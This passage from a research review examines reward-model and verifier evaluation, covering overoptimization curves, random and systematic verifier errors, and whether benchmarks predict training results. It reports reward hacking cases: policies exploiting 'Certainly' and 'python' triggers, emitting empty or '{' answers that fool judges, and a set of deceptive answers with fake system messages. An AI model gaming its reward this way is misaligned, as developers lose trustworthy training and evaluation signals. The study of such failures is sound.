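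This worst-case result shows that a reward model can fail despite a low average error, but not that a typical one does. The pattern also occurs in practice. When Huang and colleagues had an OpenAssistant reward model choose among solutions to school maths problems, accuracy at first rose with N and then fell, while the reward model's score kept rising. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* finds that best-of-N can still be exploited when success means winning pairwise comparisons, so the choice of measure doesn't seem to be the cause.

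Replacing the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty can help, because chi-squared divergence penalizes large increases in an answer's probability much more heavily. The optimal policy then multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows linearly with its score rather than exponentially. In the example, a chi-squared penalty with β = 0.1 would leave the faulty answers at about 1.1% instead of 96%. However, the two penalties aren't equally strict at the same β, and the chi-squared penalty would limit a rare but excellent answer just as much.

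*Correlated Proxies* (2024) tested this kind of penalty in several environments known for reward hacking, where it often achieved a higher true reward than a KL penalty. The paper also proposed a definition of reward hacking, which *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) adopts. Under this definition, reward hacking occurs when the measured reward correlates with the true reward under the starting policy, but optimizing the measured reward produces a policy with a lower true reward than the starting one. A good result on the starting policy's answers is therefore not evidence against reward hacking, because the definition requires it.

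### How true quality rises and then falls

Tracking true quality during optimization takes many gold labels, which are expensive to collect from people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to compare 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained proxy reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these comparisons and kept the rest for validation. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-N or PPO, and tracked the policy's gold score, which played no part in the optimization.

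They measured how far the optimized policy had moved from the starting one by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between them. For best-of-N, the divergence is $\log N-(N-1)/N$, which is 1.8 for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. Two simple curves fitted the gold scores well:

$$R_{\text{BoN}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The gold score starts at 0 by definition. The coefficient α describes the early gains, and β (not the KL penalty here) describes how quickly overoptimization reduces them. Each method has its own α and β.

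Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-N. The gold score peaks at 1.0 when $d=\alpha/2\beta=2$, or N is about 150. By N = 60,000 it has fallen to 0.66, while the proxy score has kept rising. For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and then declines more gradually.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-N curve using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and the curve then correctly predicted the gold scores for samples of up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimization. The study also found weak evidence that proxies with the same validation loss were equally robust, whatever their size and amount of training data. This supports the use of fixed tests, at least for reward models of one family trained on the same gold labels.

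Two other results were less expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its highest gold score at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion, so the larger policy did not exploit the proxy faster. A KL penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve without improving the gold score at a given distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their training settings.

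Random noise in the proxy can't easily explain why the gold score falls. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high proxy score selects partly for quality and partly for noise. With equal variances, half of any gain in the proxy score is real, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy learns to reward length, and the policy keeps adding text long after the extra length stops improving its answers.

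Noise alone can make an accurate judge fail under optimization if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than exponentially as they get larger. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show that some policies can then earn an arbitrarily high score with no more true quality than the starting model, despite a KL penalty. With light-tailed errors, relaxing the penalty leads to ever higher true quality. The reward models they examined appeared to be light-tailed, so the result describes a risk for future reward models more than it explains Gao and colleagues' curves.

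Later work broadly supports the rise and fall. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that DPO and similar methods also deteriorate as the policy moves further from its starting point, even though they train no separate reward model. The maths results from Huang and colleagues are useful support because whether a maths answer is correct doesn't depend on another reward model.

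The exact curves are harder to apply to other cases. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the whole curve, including its peak, must depend on how many comparisons the reward model was trained on. A KL distance that is safe for one reward model may therefore be too large for another. Gao and colleagues warned that the curves might not hold for policies capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy, which theirs were not. Their gold model was the same general kind of reward model as the proxies, so it may have shared some of the proxies' errors, which the experiment could not detect.

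### Why random errors do less harm

The argument so far assumes that the judge makes the same mistake every time the faulty answer appears. If its errors were random, a policy would have nothing to learn from them. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines a verifier's error as random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and as systematic if it also depends on the question or on some other feature of the answer, such as a keyword.

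With random errors, a correct answer earns an average reward equal to the true-positive rate (TPR), and a wrong one earns the false-positive rate (FPR). The direction of learning depends on the difference, known as Youden's index:

$$J=\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}.$$

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that under GRPO the average advantage of correct answers exceeds that of wrong ones by $J/\sigma$, where $J$ is the share of correct answers the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose half of the answers are correct, and the verifier accepts 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Then $J$ is 0.4, $\sigma$ is 0.49, and the advantage gap is 0.82, compared with 2 for a perfect verifier. The policy still moves towards correct answers, but more slowly. In the paper's theoretical model,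 if $J$ is positive, the policy eventually becomes as accurate as it would with a perfect verifier. If $J$ is zero it learns nothing, and if $J$ is negative it gets worse. Rad and colleagues found the same turning point when they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python with artificially corrupted verdicts.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested how well training withstands random verifier errors. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short programming problems, using unit tests as the verifier, and sometimes inverted all the test results for a group of eight answers. Inverting a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage in it. With an inversion probability of $p$, the expected advantages are $(1-2p)$ times the correct ones, so 20% noise reduces them to 60% of their correct values. The average test score on 90 other problems stayed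 within 1 percentage point of the noise-free result (89.0%) at noise rates up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%, but dropped substantially at 40%.

The title overstates the evidence. At 20% noise, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The effect also depends on how the errors are grouped. In a few runs with 10% noise, inverting individual answers or test results lowered the best score by about 4 points, compared with about 1 point for inverting whole groups. Most importantly, Plesner and colleagues resampled the noise each time a problem came up, so the verifier had no persistent weakness for the policy to exploit.

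They also replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted the test results. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 87.1%. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy reached 70.4% early on and then fell to 65.2%, while the judge's rewards kept rising. Both judges recognized over 90% of correct results, so failure to recognize them is unlikely to be the main problem. The decline looks like overoptimization, but each judge was used in only one run, and the rewards and test scores come from different problems.

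In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude that the structure of a verifier's errors matters more than their rate. Random errors mostly slow learning down, but they can lower the final result when the training budget is limited. In Rad and colleagues' experiments, the trained model scored 20.8 with no errors. At $J=0.3$, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. Some models are much more sensitive to errors than the theory predicts. In one study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when rewards were inverted for 30% of the questions, although $J$ was still 0.4.

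### Why systematic errors are different

If a verifier makes a systematic error, its $J$ changes as the policy changes. Suppose half of a policy's answers are correct, 49.9% contain ordinary mistakes and 0.1% contain a fault that the verifier always accepts. The verifier also accepts 90% of the correct answers and none of the ordinary mistakes. Its false-positive rate is then 0.2% and its $J$ is about 0.90, so it would look excellent on a fixed test.

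Training removes the ordinary mistakes because they earn no reward. The only wrong answers left are the faulty ones, which the verifier always accepts. The verifier has not changed, but its false-positive rate is now 100% and $J$ is −0.1. Faulty answers now earn more on average than correct ones (1.0 against 0.9), so training makes them more common.

Egashira and colleagues planted errors of this kind in a verifier for sums with decimals. In one experiment the verifier accepted any answer containing "Certainly", and in another it accepted any answer containing "python". With a perfect verifier, the policy's accuracy reached 85.6%, according to Gupta and Joshi. With "Certainly" it levelled off at 64.3%, and with "python" it fell to 0.6%. In the "Certainly" experiment, the policy learned to open with that word and then usually solved the problem correctly, so the exploit did little direct harm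 but removed the incentive to improve. In the "python" experiment, it learned to write code it could not run and then make up the result.

A verifier's initial error rate did not reliably predict how well the policy would do. Egashira and colleagues also tested a verifier that accepted wrong answers if they were close enough to the right one. Within about 50 steps, it was accepting nearly every answer, and the policy stopped improving. They then halved the range of accepted wrong answers by keeping only those on one side of the right answer. This verifier made fewer errors at the start, but the policy ended up worse, probably because the rewards now pushed its answers consistently in one direction, either too high or too low.

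False negatives did surprisingly little harm. A verifier that rejected every answer in English turned down almost all correct answers at first, but this only delayed learning. The Qwen policy switched to Chinese, and the OLMo policy added repetitive words that caused errors in the language detector. Both then learned to do the sums. A policy can learn to avoid whatever triggers false negatives and still solve the problem, but false positives can teach it to stop solving the problem.

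Not every systematic false positive leads to exploitation. When Egashira and colleagues tried many three-word phrases as triggers, those that were rare at the start and appeared with wrong answers tended to disappear during training. This agrees with Shang and colleagues' theorem and suggests that the 0.1% example describes what strong or prolonged optimization can do, not what it usually does. Whether a pattern is exploited depends roughly on its exposure, which combines how often the starting policy produces it and how often the judge accepts it, and on whether it interferes with correct answers.

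Grading errors that nobody planted can also remain harmless. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), incomplete unit tests accepted programs that stricter tests would have rejected, which raised a policy's training reward by 8.37 points. Nearly half of the extra reward went to programs with real bugs, but the policy's results on new problems stayed within a margin fixed in advance. Three unrelated models already produced the same wrong programs before training, so the tests were rewarding existing mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that these false positives did not become more common over 800 steps.

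Natural errors can be just as destructive as planted ones, though. Gupta and Joshi report that in the study by Zhao and colleagues that found verifiers accepting empty replies, one policy learned to output only the words "Thought Process:" in 94% of its answers. They also describe an experiment in which 5 of 10 runs against the same judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers. The runs differed only in their random seeds, so no test of the judge alone could have predicted which ones would collapse.

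A judge can also become less accurate without any exploitation, because a better policy makes mistakes that are harder to spot. Gupta and Joshi cite a study, which involved no training, where a verifier without reference answers rejected 68% of the wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. Nobody has directly measured how much fixed tests understate the false positives that a policy finds during reinforcement learning. Of the 46 training studies in their review, 44 used a Qwen model.

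## Does benchmark accuracy predict how well a reward model guides selection and training?

Developers use these benchmarks mainly to choose a reward model before they pay for a training run. Several groups have tested whether the scores help with that choice. They optimized a policy against each of several reward models of known accuracy and checked whether the more accurate ones produced better results.

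A "better result" can mean a better policy when training stops, or a policy whose quality holds up as optimization continues. Suppose a policy trained on reward model F rises from 50 to 60 on a test of true quality and stays there, while a policy trained on reward model G reaches 65 after 200 steps, then falls to 40 by step 1,000. G is the better choice for a developer who has the gold labels needed to stop at step 200, but F is safer for everyone else because it resists exploitation. Most of the experiments measured the policy's quality at only one point.

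### Ten reward models that differ only in label noise

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same preference data, each with a different share of the labels flipped. Each model in turn served as the gold standard for the other nine, the proxies, which gave 90 pairs of proxy and gold model. They measured a proxy's accuracy by how often it agreed with the gold model on RewardBench's answers. They then optimized the same Llama model against each proxy with best-of-N and with PPO, leaving out the KL penalty.

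To measure the outcome, they compared the policy trained on the proxy, $\pi$, with a policy trained on the gold model under the same settings, $\pi^*$:

$$\text{NDR}=\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_0)}.$$

Here $J$ is a policy's average gold score and $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. If the average gold score starts at 1 and rises to 3 after training on the gold model but to 2 after training on the proxy, the ratio is 0.5, so training on the proxy produced half the gain of training on the gold model.

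The Spearman correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. (A Spearman correlation compares two rankings, with 1 for identical order and 0 for no relationship.) Wen and colleagues call the link weak, which seems harsh for best-of-N. But for PPO, accuracy did not reliably identify the best reward model. Each time, they ranked the policy trained on the most accurate proxy among the nine policies, then averaged the reciprocals of its ranks. The average was 0.52, roughly what it would be if the policy always ranked second, compared with 0.31 for choosing at random.

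These figures probably overstate how well accuracy predicts a reward model's performance in selection and training. The ten reward models share a base model and differ only in how many wrong labels they learned from, whereas the models on a public leaderboard also differ in size, training data and base model. The gold model is also easier to imitate than people are. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model in such experiments is usually much larger than the proxies, to represent preferences too complex for a reward model to capture fully. In this experiment, the gold model was no larger than the proxies.

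The correlation also depended on which answers the accuracy test used. Accuracy was most predictive for best-of-N when the test paired mediocre right answers with poor wrong ones, and for PPO when it paired excellent right answers with mediocre wrong ones. PPO moves the policy further, so more of the run involves comparing good answers with each other. A benchmark whose wrong answers are obviously bad therefore tests a skill that matters mostly at the start of training.

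How well accuracy predicted results also depended on the prompts used to measure it. Under best-of-N, accuracy on one category of prompts, such as code, usually predicted the results in that category well. But under PPO, the maths results correlated less with accuracy on maths prompts (0.15) than with accuracy on safety prompts (0.31). Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompts influence one another during PPO training.

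Two changes to the test set did little to make accuracy a better predictor. Taking the test answers from the policy itself raised accuracy's correlation with PPO results from 0.61 to 0.65 but lowered its correlation with best-of-N results from 0.75 to 0.64. Using five answers per prompt instead of two raised the PPO correlation from 0.64 to 0.67, but the extra answers brought no significant advantage for PPO when Wen and colleagues held the cost of labelling constant.

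### Human votes on the trained models

That experiment used another reward model in place of people, whereas *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) used votes from real users. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is training on the scores of a reward model that has learned from human preferences.) The study used each of nine popular reward models that did well on RewardBench to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO. For each of 8,000 prompts, the Llama model generated 16 answers. The answer that the reward model ranked highest became the chosen answer, and one of the others, picked at random, became the rejected one. The nine trained models were then put on Chatbot Arena, where users compare two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. The experiment collected 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024.

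The table shows the resulting Arena scores next to each reward model's average accuracy on pairs of right and wrong answers to standard tests of knowledge, math, science, coding and instruction following.

| Reward model | Accuracy on right and wrong answers (%) | Arena score of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 60 | 1204 |
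| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 64 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 61 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 61 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 63 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 61 | 1172 |

Before training, the Llama model scored 1178. Training with the best reward model raised this by 38 points, which corresponds to winning about 55% of votes against the untrained version. Training with four of the nine reward models lowered the score slightly, although those differences are within the margin of error.

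RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena scores, so developers could no longer use RewardBench to choose among the leading reward models. The correlation doesn't mean that a high RewardBench score does harm, because all nine models were near the top of the RewardBench leaderboard and their scores differed little.

Preference Proxy Evaluations, the benchmark that Frick and colleagues built from this work, did better. Its main component is 16,038 pairs of answers from 20 chatbots, each pair with a user's vote. A reward model's accuracy on these pairs had a correlation of 0.77 with the Arena score of the chatbot trained with that reward model. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. Some of accuracy's lead may be luck, because the comparison covered only nine reward models and accuracy was one of seven measures.

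Measures of how well a reward model ranks the 20 chatbots had almost no correlation with the outcome. This is probably because a reward model can rank chatbots correctly by recognising the general quality of the stronger ones, but in DPO it has to choose between answers from the same policy.

Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's weaker categories predicted the Arena score slightly better than its average did, with a correlation of up to 0.80 compared with 0.77. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area during training. The idea is plausible, but the difference is far too small to support it. InternLM2-7B also counts against it. It preferred the right answer in only 44% of the coding pairs, the lowest figure of the nine models, but the policy trained with it came third.

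DPO is also a poor test of whether a policy will exploit a reward model's errors. The policy wrote all its answers before training began, and the strongest selection pressure came from picking the best of 16 answers. The policy therefore had no chance to find an error in the reward model and keep exploiting it.

### RewardBench 2 predicts selection much better than training

Malik and colleagues compared reward models' RewardBench 2 scores with their performance in both selection and training. In the best-of-N selection test, 113 reward models each chose among 16 answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, on seven standard tests that include mathematics, coding and factual questions. The models' RewardBench 2 scores correlated with their average results on these tests at 0.87.

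Accuracy on the Factuality domain predicted these results best. Accuracy on Focus, the domain whose answers are most clearly designed to mislead, predicted them less well. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the choice of tests, none of which directly measures whether an answer sticks to the question. In ordinary selection, a reward model's ability to reject deliberately misleading answers may matter less than its ability to judge facts correctly.

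The training experiments used 17 reward models to train the same policy, a Tulu model, with PPO. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training. The table groups the reward models by how closely they match the policy.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, decent or good | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
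| Built on Tulu, poor | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, trained on different prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

Among the nine matched models, a 19-point gap in benchmark score had no visible effect on the policy. The three Llama-based models had the highest benchmark scores of all 17 models and the best results in best-of-16, but PPO with the top scorer improved the policy by only 0.4 points.

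Calculated from the published scores, the correlation between RewardBench 2 and PPO results is 0.72 across all 17 reward models, but −0.72 without the three poor ones. For the remaining 14, the correlation between RewardBench 2 and best-of-16 results is 0.66. The negative figure is not a general estimate, because Malik and colleagues deliberately included mismatched models with high scores, but it shows how much such correlations depend on the reward models in the sample. Including a few very poor models can make a benchmark look informative to a developer who would never have considered using them.

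The loss from a mismatch is surprising because Tulu and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were both built from the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B, and differ only in their later training. Even with the same preference data and learning rate, reward models built on Tulu led to PPO results of 59.5 and 60.3, compared with 56.4 when built on Llama Instruct. A weaker KL penalty did not remove the gap, and three other benchmarks, RM-Bench, Preference Proxy Evaluations and the first RewardBench, also failed to predict it.

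Malik and colleagues don't establish the cause. They advise copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to one's own base model, instead of downloading the reward model itself.

### How an accurate reward model can be a slow teacher

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so a reward model with perfect accuracy is always the best possible choice. Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the differences between scores, and Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be nearly useless for training.

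Suppose a policy gives one of three answers to a prompt, each with a probability of one third, and two reward models score them.

| Answer | True quality | Score from P | Score from Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.0 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.48 | 0.5 |

P ranks all three pairs correctly, while Q puts C above B, so Q's accuracy is 67%. The basic form of policy gradient changes each answer's logit (the adjustable number that determines its probability) in proportion to the answer's probability times the difference between its score and the average score. With P, A's logit rises by 0.0067 per unit of training time and C's falls by the same amount. With Q, A's logit rises by 0.167 and B's falls by the same amount. At the start of training, true quality therefore improves at a rate of 0.0022 with P and 0.028 with Q, which is 12.5 times as fast even though Q is less accurate.

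The quantity that differs is the reward variance, the average squared distance of a score from the mean over the policy's own answers. It is 0.00027 for P and 0.167 for Q. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the policy's expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

$$\big(\text{average reward variance}\big)^{-1/3}.$$

A reward model with a thousandth of the variance therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. The bound applies to both the reward model's own score and true quality.

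Multiplying P's scores by 25 would solve the problem in this example. GRPO does something similar when it divides by the standard deviation of each group, so the example applies to methods without that step. Rescaling all of a reward model's scores together doesn't always help, though, because the model may use most of its range on answers that the policy never writes and give nearly equal scores to the answers it does write. A reward model can therefore suit one policy and not another. This may partly explain the mismatch losses in RewardBench 2's experiments, but nobody has checked whether it does.

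In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with a policy-gradient method called RLOO, and treated ArmoRM's scores as the true quality of its answers. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of Pythia's own answers and answers from an existing collection called UltraFeedback. A sixth, artificial reward model kept ArmoRM's ranking but shrank the gaps between scores, so it had perfect accuracy and low variance.

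Training with the artificial model raised true quality much more slowly than training with less accurate ones. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The negative correlation is largely due to the artificial model, which was designed to combine perfect accuracy with a poor result. These results from six reward models illustrate the theorem but provide little evidence of how often low variance causes problems in practice.

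Razin and colleagues ran an experiment closer to a developer's situation, using public reward models. They chose four with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9 and trained several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies with each. Which reward model worked best depended on the policy. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every policy, and policies trained on it gained the most reward, but its errors kept this from producing a larger gain in true quality. High variance therefore makes reward rise faster, but accuracy still determines whether true quality rises with it.

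### Reward models with equal accuracy can differ in resistance to exploitation

A reward model that improves a policy slowly isn't necessarily exploitable. P in the example above would never reward a policy for getting worse, however long training lasted, while a reward model that improves a policy quickly at first may do so later. Razin and colleagues saw signs of this. Some less accurate reward models outperformed ArmoRM itself early in training, but with further training, true quality levelled off sooner and could decline.

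Wen and colleagues worked out how much of a gain in the proxy score would be real, at a given accuracy, if the proxy's only errors were independent, normally distributed noise. They computed the relationship numerically, but it simplifies to

$$\text{real share of the gain}=\cos^2\!\big(\pi\,(1-\text{accuracy})\big),$$

where $\pi$ is the number 3.14… and not a policy. An accuracy of 60% gives a real share of 10%, 75% gives 50%, and 90% gives 90%. If all errors were of this kind, accuracy would be all a developer needed to know, and true quality would never fall.

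Their best-of-N results did not fit this curve. As N grew, gold scores hardly declined for any proxy when the gold model was trained on clean labels, but declined noticeably for nearly all proxies when it was trained with 15% of the labels flipped. Some proxies whose gold scores declined were about as accurate as others whose scores did not. Reward models with similar accuracy can therefore differ considerably in how well they resist exploitation, even when they are as alike as these.

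The kind of answers used to measure accuracy seems to matter more here. Razin and colleagues trained one reward model only on UltraFeedback answers, and its accuracy was 76% on other UltraFeedback answers but 59% on the policy's. Another, trained only on the policy's answers, had an accuracy of 63% on UltraFeedback answers and 66% on the policy's. A benchmark made of existing answers would rank the first model well above the second. In their experiments, reward models that were strong on existing answers but weak on the policy's worked poorly for training and tended to cause reward hacking.

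Two of the other studies offer little evidence on this outcome. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each PPO run, so a policy that reached 60 and then collapsed would look the same as one that stayed at 60. Frick and colleagues saw many reward models overoptimize on coding problems with samples of at most 32 answers, but their Arena scores come from DPO, which gave a policy little opportunity to exploit a reward model's errors. They note that their best-of-N measures, which predicted the Arena scores less well than accuracy did, might be more useful for training methods with a higher risk of overoptimization.

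### One right solution against many wrong ones

RewardMATH, a benchmark from *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, is designed to resemble optimization more closely than RewardBench's maths items do. It compares one right solution with several wrong ones of similar form, rather than with a single wrong one. Its scores correlated strongly and positively with the results of optimized policies, while RewardBench's correlated only weakly.

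Testing with more wrong solutions per problem can separate reward models that have the same pairwise accuracy. Suppose S and T both have a pairwise accuracy of 90%. S fails completely on one problem in ten and is perfect on the rest. On every problem, T scores one wrong solution in ten above all the right ones. With nine wrong solutions per problem, S passes 90% of the items, but T passes only $0.9^9$, or 39%. If each model chooses among 64 solutions, half of them wrong, S picks a wrong one on about 10% of the problems and T on 97%, because T nearly always overrates at least one of the 32 wrong solutions.

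Several of the same researchers followed this up with a broader comparison of test designs. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, used 14 public reward models and two policies, MetaMATH-Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They first measured how far each reward model's score and true quality drift apart in best-of-N. For this they fitted the curves from Gao and colleagues to samples of up to 1,024 solutions and calculated

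$$\gamma=\frac{\int_0^k|f(x)-g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx},$$

where $f$ is the gold curve, $g$ is the reward model's own curve and $x$ is the distance from the starting policy. If the two curves coincide, $\gamma$ is 0. The gold score was either the verdict of a strong reward model or simply whether the solution was correct.

Measuring $\gamma$ takes over 500,000 scores per reward model, so Kim and colleagues looked for a test that predicts it from fewer scores. They compared 16 test designs on problems from the standard MATH500 set. The table covers nine of these designs. It gives $r^2$, the share of the variation in $\gamma$ that the test score accounts for, with correctness as the gold score.

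| Right solutions | Wrong solutions | Scoring rule | $r^2$, MetaMATH policy | $r^2$, Llama policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 from an early version of GPT-4 | Single pair | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Human | 1 from a random model | Single pair | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o rewrite | 1 from a random model | Single pair | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o rewrite | 3 styles of one GPT-4o solution | Beat all | 0.21 | 0.07 |
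| 3 styles of one GPT-4o solution | 3 styles of one GPT-4o solution | Average of pairs | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4o rewrite | 3 from random models | Beat all | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o rewrite | 9 from random models | Beat all | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o rewrite | 9 from random models | Average of pairs | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| 3 from random models | 3 from random models | Beat all | 0.94 | 0.84 |

The first row uses the design of RewardBench's maths items, and its score barely predicts $\gamma$. Human solutions averaged 219 tokens and machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could tell them apart by length. Having GPT-4o rewrite the human solutions step by step removed most of this length difference. With one wrong solution from a random model, the rewriting raised $r^2$ from 0.25 to 0.82 for the MetaMATH policy and from 0.22 to 0.60 for the Llama policy.

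RM-Bench's design, which presents one right and one wrong solution in three styles each, did only moderately well. Rewriting a wrong solution in another style keeps its error, so the three versions test only one mistake, whereas wrong solutions from three different models usually contain three. Requiring the right solution to beat every wrong one also predicted $\gamma$ better than averaging over pairs did, as expected from the example of S and T. In most of its domains, RewardBench 2 uses wrong answers from different models and requires the right answer to beat them all.

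Although $\gamma$ is called the "degree of overoptimization", it measures the gap between the two curves, not whether true quality falls. For example, a reward model whose errors are pure noise might have a gold curve of $f(x)=0.5x$ and its own curve of $g(x)=x$. True quality rises throughout, but $\gamma$ is 1. A second model with the same $g$ but $f(x)=x(1-0.25x)$ has a $\gamma$ of only 0.68, even though its true quality peaks at $x=2$ and has begun to fall by the end of the range that Kim and colleagues used. The second model is therefore less overoptimized by this measure, although it is the only one of the two that a policy could exploit.

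So $\gamma$ combines a reward model's usefulness with its resistance to exploitation, which helps explain why it tracked downstream results so well, with an $r^2$ above 0.7 for PPO. Its close match with best-of-64 results on MATH500 is also partly expected, because both measures use the same reward model to select solutions to the same problems.

Kim and colleagues warn against designing a benchmark only to predict $\gamma$. Up to a point, designs that predicted $\gamma$ better also predicted the results of PPO training better, but the designs that predicted $\gamma$ best did not. One design with an $r^2$ close to 0.9 for $\gamma$ reached 0.74 for PPO results, while another reached more than 0.83. They see this as a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The warning is sensible, since $\gamma$ comes from best-of-N and PPO can push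 a policy much further. But the evidence is thin, because with 14 reward models an $r^2$ of 0.74 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9.

All these studies also measured accuracy on prompts that closely matched those used for selection or training, an advantage that a public benchmark lacks. Kim and colleagues measured accuracy and $\gamma$ on the same set of problems, and Wen and colleagues found that just rewriting the test prompts weakened the link between accuracy and PPO results. A developer whose training prompts differ from the benchmark's should expect lower correlations than those in the table.

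## Does benchmark accuracy predict which LLM judges a policy learns to fool?

Fine-tuning an LLM judge for its task usually makes it more accurate on a fixed test than prompting alone. Several groups have trained policies against both prompted and fine-tuned judges while tracking gold labels. In one experiment, a policy learned to exploit a fine-tuned verifier but not the less accurate model it was fine-tuned from.

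### A more accurate verifier that failed in training

When a reference answer exists, the simplest verifier is a program that compares it with the policy's final answer. Such programs almost never accept a wrong answer, but they can reject a right one, such as 45° when the reference is π/4. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *From Accuracy to Robustness* that these programs reject 14% of correct answers on average. To recover these answers, the researchers had a language model recheck every answer the program rejected.

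That model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. Huang and colleagues used it as released and also fine-tuned it on about 20,000 responses whose verdicts agreed with GPT-4o's. On a fixed test of answers that the program had rejected, fine-tuning raised the model's precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) from 68% to 73% and its recall (the share of correct answers that it accepts) from 49% to 62%.

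The original model was less accurate than the fine-tuned one but worked better in training. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, trained with GRPO and no KL term. Its best average on six maths tests was 55.0 with the program alone, 57.3 with the program and the original model, and 55.6 with the program and the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned verifier's rewards rose sharply after about 450 steps, and by the end of the run GPT-4o, which supplied the gold labels, judged far fewer of the policy's answers correct.

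The policy had learned to answer with a single "{" or long strings of random characters. In one problem, the sum of 1/10, 2/20 and 3/30, the reference answer was 0.3. Given only "{", the verifier generated reasoning that treated the answer as a set containing 0.3, equated that set with the number, and concluded that the answer was correct.

The same verifier also failed on a second set of maths problems and on general science questions, where its rewards diverged from the gold labels after about 200 steps. The policy trained on the science questions scored 35.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a difficult science test, compared with 36.4% before training and 41.4% when the program was the only verifier.

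Fine-tuning may not be the only cause. The prompt that Huang and colleagues print for untuned verifiers includes an instruction to reject nonsensical answers such as random strings, and the one for fine-tuned verifiers does not. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because another fine-tuned verifier without that instruction did well in training.

### Answers that contain no solution

To find out how common such weaknesses are, Huang and colleagues built the set of deceptive answers that Lyu and colleagues later reused. It pairs each of 471 maths problems with one answer from each of 13 families, including lone symbols, 1,000 random characters, fake system messages and bare claims that the answer is correct. None of these answers solves the problem, so a verifier should reject them all.

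The table gives results for the four verifiers used in training runs. Precision and recall are again measured on answers that the comparison program rejected.

| Verifier | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Deceptive answers accepted (%) | Exploited in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
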